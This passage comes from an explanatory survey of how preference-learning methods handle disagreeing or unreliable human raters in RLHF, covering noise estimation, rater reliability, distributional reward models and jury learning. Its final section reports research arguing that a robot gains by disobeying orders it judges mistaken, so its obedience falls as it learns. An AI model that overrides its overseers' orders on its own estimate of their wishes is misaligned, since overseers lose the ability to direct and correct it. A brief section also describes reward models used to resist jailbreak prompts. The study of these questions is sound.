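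Luo and colleagues' method gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trust the label) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly disagrees with the label. When they fine-tuned a language model on data with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and was higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Reversing every label and every weight leaves their formula unchanged, so they start from an ordinary DPO fit, which takes the labels as given. Their guarantees assume a single true direction of preference, which the flipped labels contradict.

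### Allowing for what raters know

When few raters can check a claim, most of them may be wrong about it. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan argue that this is one reason reward models give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual accuracy. They adjust the Bradley-Terry formula for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given what the rater knows and can judge.

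Suppose 20 of 100 raters can check a medical claim, and 90% of them choose the accurate response. The other 80 can't check it, and only 40% of them choose the accurate response because the inaccurate one reads better. The accurate response gets 18 + 32 = 50 votes, which is a tie. If the formula gives the 80 uninformed raters a reliability of zero on this comparison, the accurate response wins with 90% of the remaining votes.

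Dawid and Skene's method could go wrong here, because it estimates raters' reliability from their votes, and most of the raters are uninformed. Information about what raters know has to come from another source, such as their training or a test. Singhal and colleagues tried their approach where raters were likely to be unreliable, and found that the resulting models gave more weight to factuality than models trained with existing methods. *The Expertise Problem* similarly argues that in reinforcement learning from several teachers, how far to trust a piece of feedback depends on both the teacher and the part of the task.

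The adjustment makes most sense for facts, where raters presumably want the accurate response and would change their votes if they could check. It is harder to justify for other qualities. Ben's ignorance of medicine is a good reason to discount his vote on whether a medical answer is correct, but not his vote on whether it is too long. But a single vote between two responses combines both judgments.

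### Reliability weighting in practice

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's equations to preference data. Each comparison has three possible true answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie), so each rater has a three-by-three error table. The paper drops comparisons that the method classifies as ties and gives the others more weight in training when reliable raters agree. At a typical setting, a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

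The experiments used helpfulness ratings from MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and a subset of HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). The baselines were DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, all trained on a simple combination of the raters' votes. The table gives win rates in percent before and after adding the new method, for versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for its preference for long answers.

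| Dataset and baseline | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
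| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Most results improved, but the largest gains came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, in runs where the baseline had left the model worse than it was before any preference training. In the other runs, the typical gain was a little under two points.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from identifying reliable raters. The new method classified far more comparisons as ties, 29% instead of 12% in MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2, so the models trained on fewer contested comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter on MultiPref that removed the comparisons raters felt least sure about. It raised Llama's Arena-Hard score with DPO from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of the full method's gain, but captured less of the gain on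 AlpacaEval. Dropping an equal number of close votes without estimating raters' reliability would be a more direct comparison.

HelpSteer2 also has no rater IDs. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, so "rater 3" means whoever gave the third rating. They found systematic differences between the positions, but a position's reliability score is weak evidence about any one person. In MultiPref, which has IDs, the average reliability was 0.65. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had rated very few items.

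In training, Huang and colleagues use their hidden true preference to decide which response counts as better and which comparisons to drop, although they write that it is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". The benchmarks wouldn't show whether training this way hurt people with unusual tastes, because they report one judge's verdicts averaged over all the prompts.

### What a noise estimate measures

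Other methods estimate how many of a dataset's labels are wrong without using repeated votes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's first preference dataset, HH-RLHF, presenting the data in a different order each time. For each comparison, they averaged the difference between the two responses' scores across the ten models. For about 25% of the training labels, the average favored the response that the rater had rejected, and the researchers describe these labels as incorrect.

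Some of these labels are surely errors. For a question about how to study efficiently, one rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. On average, the existing reward models scored the rater's choice 5.86 points lower than the advice. One version of the method replaces each label with the probability implied by this average gap, which here changes the label from 1 to 0.003. In effect, it trains a new reward model on the predictions of the earlier ones.

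As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF's validation data. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels that the reward models supported most strongly, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of those they contradicted most strongly. This is good evidence that GPT-4 and the reward models judge responses by a similar standard, but they may also have the same biases. In *AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 chose the longer response slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

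In another test, a reward model trained only on the 20% of labels with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation data. This result was likely whether the labels came from slips or from people like Ben, because picking out labels that contradict the general pattern gives a set with the opposite pattern.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher estimate. It counts the labels flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

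| Dataset | Labels from | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and LLMs | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | LLMs | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 47.8% estimate for SHP could have causes other than random rater error. If that share of labels were random flips of a true answer, a perfect model could match only 52% of them, and the dataset would be nearly worthless. But in the earlier example, where 73 raters firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, an ideal classifier would contradict 27% of the votes even though nobody had made a mistake. A classifier would also contradict many labels if it were poor at predicting them. HH-RLHF's two estimates, 25% and 39%, show how much the result depends on the method.

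The format of the data may matter even more. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of single responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons. Pan and colleagues work with one response at a time, and their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice its 160,800 training comparisons, so they probably labeled each response separately as chosen or rejected. When both responses in a pair are good, a classifier given only the rejected one may well classify it as good. The flag would then result from separating the pair, not from an error by the rater.

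*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) uses a clearer definition, counting a preference as noisy if it disagrees with a ground truth such as the preferences of domain experts. It cites an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences are noisy. For matters of taste, though, that figure only measures how often crowdworkers and experts differ.

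Pan and colleagues' training method also relies on similar responses having similar labels. It borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to buyers at the lowest total cost. The method matches the dataset's labels with the reward model's predictions. In place of a shipping cost, each match has a penalty, which is higher if the two responses differ in content or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method matches only a set share of the labels and leaves out those with the highest penalties. For an expected error rate of 20%, it matches 80% of the labels.

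They tested it on the three datasets with low noise estimates, after deliberately flipping 20% of the training labels. The table shows how much of the variation in the unflipped test labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 15 other methods | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 8.7% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 39.5% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.2% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

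The method clearly helps with artificial flips, though its lead over the best alternative is small. Language models trained with the resulting rewards were also somewhat safer. Qwen's safety score on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

The experiment doesn't show what the method would do with HH-RLHF or SHP, where the flagged labels are real votes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are, and that this could fail if the errors follow a pattern. It could also fail for correct labels that are rare. Ben's approval of a long answer for someone in mourning may look inconsistent with his votes on similar-looking prompts, and the method would then leave it out among the first.

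### The consistent dissenter

Dawid and Skene's method can treat a preference as an error even when every item has several votes and each vote is linked to its rater. Suppose Ana, Cara and Ben all vote on the same comparisons. Ana and Cara always agree. Ben always votes for the response he prefers, but on 40% of the comparisons he prefers the one Ana and Cara reject. The table shows the method's estimates, with one accuracy per rater to simplify the arithmetic.

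| Round | Accuracy of Ana and Cara | Accuracy of Ben | Probability that Ana and Cara are right when Ben disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 67% |
| 1 | 87% | 73% | 94% |
| 2 | 97% | 62% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The method turns a two-to-one vote into certainty. It estimates that Ben is right only 60% of the time, even though each of his votes reports exactly what he wants.

The method could have estimated that Ben is always right and that Ana and Cara are each right 60% of the time. But it assumes that raters err independently, and two raters with 60% accuracy would then agree on only 52% of comparisons. Ana and Cara agree on all of them, so the method rates them as accurate. It doesn't account for the possibility that they share a taste. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help if two-thirds of them shared that taste. If most of them were like Ben, Ana and Cara would get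 the 60% score instead.

Ben's low score, which results from his preference for short answers, also reduces his influence on other items, including questions of fact. Suppose he correctly identifies response A as the accurate one, and a rater with an accuracy of 70% picks B. With Ben's accuracy at 60%, the probability of A is (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 39%, so the method wrongly chooses B.

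Other data would distinguish Ben from a careless rater who really is right 60% of the time.

| Evidence | Careless rater | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The same comparisons, asked twice | Gives a different answer 48% of the time | Never changes his answer |
| Ten items with known answers | Gets all ten right 0.6% of the time | Gets all ten right |
| Which response he picks when he disagrees | No pattern | Usually the shorter one |
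| Reasons for the choice | Vague, or at odds with the response | Says the other response was too long |

No single check is enough to tell error from dissent. Repeating a question doesn't catch a mistake the rater makes every time. Items with known answers test attention and knowledge, but a rater can do well on them and still apply an odd reading of "helpful" elsewhere. Raters' reasons are useful but fallible, since many of the workers in Wu's experiment justified choices they had not made. If Ben is consistent, gets the factual items right and gives reasons that fit his votes, a developer has little reason to call his dissent an error.

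### When a single true answer is a fair assumption

The assumption that each question has one correct answer is reasonable for facts, such as whether a summary contradicts its source or a program has a security hole. Raters who disagree about these can't all be right, and most would want to be corrected. The assumption is also reasonable when raters are applying someone else's standard, such as a company's style guide. But an ambiguous guide can have two faithful readings, and a rater who disagrees with the consensus may be following one of them.

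For matters of taste, a developer has to choose what to estimate before estimating rater errors. Liu and colleagues list the average preference, a group's preferences, each person's preferences, and a compromise designed to be robust. This choice affects how reliable a rater's votes are, since Ben's votes are excellent evidence of his own preferences but unreliable evidence of the average.

Many comparisons mix the two kinds of question, as when one response is both more accurate and longer. Developers can ask raters about accuracy and length separately, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for other reasons. Developers can then apply Dawid and Skene's method to the answers about accuracy and leave each rater's answers about length unchanged.

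## When raters disagree because they want different things

Recording each rater's tastes separately is worth the trouble only if tastes cause much of the disagreement in preference datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and concluded that most of it comes from unclear requests and differences over style, not from simple noise.

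### Ten causes of disagreement

Both datasets consist mainly of real requests that people sent to chatbots. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as contested if raters picked different winners, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of the pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The main release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

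The researchers drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, then three of them labeled 50 new pairs from each. The table shows the share of pairs with each cause, as reported in the 2024 preprint. The shares add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Different readings of the request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
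| Response style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to describe ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
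| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | Two ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Mistakes in a response | Two doubtful algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause in both datasets, so many disagreements are like Ben's. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters may miss or take less seriously than others. No row covers a rater who clicked the wrong button. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters would repeat their choices, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't do this because they collected no new votes. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a careless vote could easily be counted in one of those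 rows. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The shares therefore probably overestimate how often differences in taste cause disagreements, since they count every case that taste could explain.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once on the majority's choices and once on every vote. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the response they scored higher in each new pair. In the strongly contested pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

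| New pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strongly contested | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every vote made them less confident in general but hardly any better at telling the two cases apart. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model should give equal scores to two responses that split the vote evenly. But it has to score new responses from their text alone, and these models hadn't learned to recognize which texts would divide people. A language model trained on their scores would be rewarded about as much for satisfying a bare majority as for satisfying everyone.

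### When several answers will do

Comparisons can also make people seem to disagree more than they do, because a rater has to pick a winner even when both responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not acceptable, and to explain why. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, on subjects such as language, religion and work. Chua and colleagues give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question with two right answers, since Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia was formed in 1963.

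In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. A system that kept only the most accepted response would have discarded the others.

The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants said yes. They accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each response had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted by each participant, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the extra responses expressed distinct cultural viewpoints, as Chua and colleagues believe they did. The written reasons are better evidence for that. On a prompt about a village proverb, for instance, all three participants accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted a response that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation and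 not an insult.

Choosing one winner per prompt also exaggerated the gap in support between responses. The responses labeled A won on 57 prompts and those labeled C on only 14, yet A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73. Two or more responses tied for first place on 44 prompts, so some of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

A pairwise vote records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. If 100 raters would happily accept either response but all slightly prefer A, the vote is 100 to 0, just as it would be if B were dangerous.

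### How a majority can hide strength of preference

Suppose 70% of an assistant's users gain 1 from response A and nothing from response B, while the other 30% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. Raters drawn from these users choose A 70% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score 0.85 higher than B's. But the average benefit is 0.7 for A (0.7 × 1) and 3 for B (0.3 × 10). If the 30% gained only 0.1 from B, the votes would be the same, but B's average benefit would be 0.03 and A would be the better choice. The developer could not tell these two situations apart by collecting more votes on this pair.

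*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably even rank responses by their average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

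These averages assume that we can compare benefits between people, so that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1. Raters' choices provide no evidence for this, because a rater would make the same choices if all of their benefits were multiplied by 100. Most people would probably agree that money for college matters more to a poor student than a slightly shorter reply matters to a rich one, but there is no such agreement about whether Ben dislikes long answers more than Ana likes them. Asking raters how much they care would help only if they answered honestly and used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

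Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average share of the vote a response would win against each of the others. With more than two responses, this ranking doesn't simply follow the majority either. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a model that can give any response any score. The example below uses invented benefits to show how the rule works.

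| Raters | Long answer | Medium answer | One-line answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The long answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. The medium answer loses to the long one but beats the one-line answer by 100 to 0, so its count is the average of 40% and 100%, or 70%. The one-line answer's count is 20%. A reward model would therefore rank the medium answer first, even though the long answer wins every direct comparison and has the highest average benefit (6, against 1.4 for the medium answer).

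This ranking depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Without the one-line answers, the long answer would come first, even though no rater had changed their mind. Raters can also manipulate the ranking. If the 60 who like long answers falsely claimed to prefer one line to a medium answer, the medium answer's count would fall to 40%, the one-line answer's would rise to 50%, and the long answer would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. It probably matters more for raters who will use the resulting assistant than for contractors who won't.

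The reward model does rank responses by average benefit if each person's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every response. Departures caused by passing moods and careless clicks may come close to meeting these conditions, but Ben's don't because they depend on the length of the response.

### Predicting a range of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts an average score μ and a spread σ:

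P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve derived from the bell curve and similar to the logistic curve. Suppose A's average is 1 point above B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the formula gives A 92% of the votes. If A's spread rises to 2, A gets only 69%. Another version predicts a probability for each of several score levels, so it can represent two opposed camps, which a single bell curve cannot.

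Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward models were trained without labels showing which criterion applied. In the bell-curve version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. When it was trained on both, the text accounted for only 53%, a sign that something missing from the data was affecting the votes.

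They then used the predicted ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The version with score levels made this mistake for 32% of them when it ranked responses by their average scores, and for 13% when it ranked them by a pessimistic score, one that each response would exceed 99% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

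The pessimistic score works here because a response that is helpful but harmful gets a high score by one standard and a very low score by the other. But a developer who knows that a response divides people still has to decide whose preferences to favor, because the same rule would make the college chatbot worse. There, the low scores for information about the Pell Grant come from the mildly annoyed majority and the high scores come from the students who need it, so a pessimistic ranking would ignore those students.

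Distributional preference learning needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them, so it is easy to use but can't identify who prefers what. It also can't distinguish people who firmly disagree from people who keep changing their minds, because both widen the range of scores it estimates for a response.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the bell-curve version on their two datasets, it predicted raters' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for Bradley-Terry models. They restored its accuracy by modifying it to use ties and to distinguish slight from significant preferences. They also measured how often a model rated a contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one. Random guessing would score 50%, and Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 49%. The modified version scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted how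 raters would spread their scores from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These scores may be good enough for choosing pairs for people to review, but many contested pairs would still go unnoticed.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

The predicted spreads are also hard to interpret. Doubling every average and every spread in the formula above leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so a spread of 2 has no fixed meaning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two labels, called "anchors". One records whether a response is above a low quality threshold, and the other records whether it is above a high one. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good.

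Suppose the low threshold is 0 and the high one is 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one, the only bell curve that fits has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. The two probabilities determine both the average and the spread, and Fang and colleagues prove that this holds for every response the data cover. They report better reward models and better language models on four datasets where raters often disagree, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

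The method uses the share of raters who chose each response, so it works best with several votes per comparison. It also needs anchor labels for at least some responses, which preference datasets seldom include. Fang and colleagues produced these labels with existing reward models and LLM judges, so the scale for human disagreement depends on those models' ratings of what is good. Human raters could supply the labels instead, but a strict rater may set a higher bar for "good" than a generous one. Without knowing who gave each label, a developer can't correct for that difference or tell whether a wide spread reflects fixed tastes or passing moods.

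*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses similar labels and distinguishes errors from disagreements. If the chosen response in a pair has a lower quality label than the rejected one, the paper calls this a logical error and removes the pair, which affected fewer than 0.1% of pairs. If one person labels the two responses good and normal while another labels them good and bad, the paper treats the difference as a legitimate disagreement and keeps it. The reward model can represent such a split because it predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 9.

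However, both people in that example prefer the same response and differ only about how much better it is. A rater who prefers the other response doesn't fit the definition of a legitimate disagreement. For general requests, GPT-4o also supplied the quality labels, with some manual correction, so a "logical error" may be a conflict between a person's choice and GPT-4o's label. If GPT-4o labeled a long answer good and a short one normal, this rule would discard Ben's vote for the short one, even though his vote isn't illogical.

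### Removing each rater's own inconsistency first

Before comparing raters, a developer can try to remove the disagreement that comes from each rater's own inconsistency. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) do this by estimating each rater's "primary label", the one the rater would give most often if they saw the same item many times. As in Birnbaum's model, they use how often people contradict themselves to estimate p, the chance that a single answer differs from the primary label.

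Few raters see the same item many times, so Gordon and colleagues pool repeated labels from items with similar levels of disagreement. Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, with about 100,000 repeats. On comments with a vote close to 60–40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%. Correcting the vote for these slips, as Birnbaum does, changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement on such a comment comes from differences between people.

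Gordon and colleagues used the corrected labels to reassess classifiers. A common measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a classifier will rank a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The best published classifier scored 0.95 when the majority's label counted as the truth. Judged against individual people's primary labels, even a perfect predictor of the majority would score only 0.73 and would miss half of the cases in which an individual considered a comment toxic. Treating the majority as correct does little harm on two tasks with clearer answers. Always giving the majority's label would match 91% of primary labels for recognizing objects in pictures and 99.7% for identifying the meaning of an ambiguous word.

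The correction removes only part of the noise. Gordon and colleagues compared their corrected results with the actual most frequent labels of people who had labeled the same comment at least three times. The correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy between single votes and those labels. Like Birnbaum's model, it doesn't remove mistakes that a person makes every time.

To find repeats, a developer has to know which labels came from the same person. Without that record, the developer can't measure inconsistency, so a 60–40 split could come entirely from differing tastes or mostly from slips. Even with the record, the method estimates how many people hold each view, but not which of the four dissenters meant their answers. It can also erase a small minority. If one person in ten disagrees and p is 10%, slips alone could account for the dissent, so its corrected share is zero, even if the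 dissenter would give the same answer every time.

Gordon and colleagues offer a fallback for datasets that identify raters but have no repeated labels. It predicts each person's labels from those of people with similar records, as a film recommendation service might, and treats the labels it fails to predict as slips. They acknowledge that it works poorly for people whose stable views don't match those of any group. In a dataset of adult content ratings, the estimated slip rate was 5% using repeated labels but 23% using the fallback. Much of the difference may be disagreement that people would have stood by, and the labels of a consistent dissenter like Ben could again be counted as errors.

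### Choosing whose judgment counts

Several of the same researchers later built a system that keeps each rater's views separate. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer decides who should judge a comment, and the system predicts what those people would say.

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would label any comment, from the comment's text, the rater's past labels and characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
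2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by naming individuals or specifying characteristics, such as six conservatives and six liberals.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. It reports the median of these averages, and how often a different jury of the same makeup would have reached a different verdict.

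The first step in effect models each rater's judgment separately, so it can smooth out Ben's slips without replacing his taste with Ana's. In a dataset where 17,280 people had rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made the same prediction for every rater.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the dataset, and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jurors therefore affects the outcome, but the result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since there was no criterion to check them against.

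Jury learning has the heaviest data requirements of these methods. The developer needs a record of who gave each label, and of any rater characteristics used to choose jurors, which a short survey can collect. Without rater identities, the system can't model individuals and the developer has no jurors to choose. Most people in the toxicity dataset had labeled only about 20 comments, so the model also relied on what it had learned from others in the same groups. If a person's views don't follow their gender, race or politics, the model's predictions for them will lean toward the group's views until it has been trained on more of their labels.

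Simulating the raters with a language model doesn't remove the need for this data. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns how much each demographic characteristic matters to disagreement. It reports that language models given only a prompt, even with step-by-step reasoning, failed to reproduce the structure of people's disagreements.

### The system still has to give one answer

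An objection to all these methods is that a system usually has to settle on one answer anyway. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a chatbot can't send a reply that is both long and short. On this view, a reward model that picks the majority's favorite is only making a choice that someone would have to make eventually.

The objection is right that somebody will lose when a decision is shared. But a standard reward model already weighs people's interests by Borda count, usually without anyone having decided that this is the right rule. In the example with three answers, direct majority votes and average benefit both favor the long answer. Borda count favors the medium one, and so does a rule that protects whoever gains least, since everyone gains at least 1 from the medium answer. Which rule is fair can't be determined from the votes, but a developer who has kept a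 record of the disagreement, rather than only the majority's labels, can see that the rules conflict and choose between them openly.

Many of a chatbot's decisions aren't shared in this way. It can give Ana a long answer and Ben a short one if it knows or can find out which each prefers. If a request is unclear, it can ask what the user meant or answer more than one interpretation. A company can also adopt a fixed policy for contested cases, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority considers a request unsafe.

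Current evaluation methods can penalize such policies. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed. For unclear requests, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification. Of the 50 prompts that their model ranked as most divisive in one benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to abandon a policy of refusing or asking for clarification, even if it is a good one.

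Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks and examining them separately. People will keep sending these prompts, so developers still need to measure how the system handles them. Gordon and colleagues similarly object to dropping contested items from datasets, because doing so hides views that the system's users still hold.

Raters sometimes disagree less than their votes suggest. In the Malaysian study, all three participants accepted at least two of the responses on 23 of the 107 prompts. A developer could choose among those responses for some other reason, such as accuracy or cost, and still satisfy everyone asked. Pairwise votes would have hidden this by turning small preferences between acceptable answers into wins and losses.

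## When an AI assistant should correct an overseer, ask, or obey

Developers who smooth a dataset change answers that an overseer has already given. An AI assistant can face a similar choice during a task, when an overseer gives an order that looks like a mistake. The assistant could follow the order, point out the problem or ask what the overseer meant. It could also override the order and do what it estimates the overseer really wants.

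### What a robot can gain by disobeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled this choice as a repeated game between a person and a robot (any autonomous system). In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot then decides which action to take. Both aim for what the person values, but only the person knows what that is. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are the same in every round.

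The person sometimes gives the wrong order. Milli and colleagues assume that people are "noisily rational", so they order valuable actions more often than poor ones:

P(ordering an action) is proportional to e^(value / β)

Here β measures how erratic the person is. Someone with a β near 0 almost always orders the best action, and someone with a very large β gives orders almost at random. With two actions and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with values in place of scores. If one action is worth 1 point more than the other, the person orders the better one 73% of the time.

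If a person orders the better action 73% of the time, a robot that obeys every order also takes the better action 73% of the time. Another robot could treat the orders as evidence, estimate the person's weights from them and take the action those weights favor. If the same choice comes up five times, the action the person orders most often is the better one 88% of the time, so by the fifth round the robot that learns from all the orders does better than the obedient one. Orders about other choices help too, because they depend on the same weights.

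Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as

advantage = average value of the robot's action − average value of the ordered action

Once the robot in the example has learned the weights, it follows 73% of orders and gains 1 point on the other 27%, an advantage of 0.27. It gains nothing when it obeys, because its action is then the same as the one ordered, so any advantage requires some disobedience.

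Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right model, making the best use of the orders so far, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns, its advantage over the obedient robot approaches the largest possible, and its obedience falls until it follows only the orders that are right. Erratic people eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

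### How this compares with a model of a judge

Goldberg's models beat his clinicians for much the same reason. They also learned from many judgments and filtered out the occasional errors in individual ones. The table matches the terms of the lens model equation with their closest counterparts in the obedience model.

| Lens model equation | Obedience model | What the theorems assume |
|---|---|---|
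| 1 − Rs, the judge's inconsistency | How far orders fall short of the best action | Depends on β |
| G, the match between the judge's weights and the best ones | The match between the weights the robot learns and the person's true weights | Approaches 1 with enough orders |
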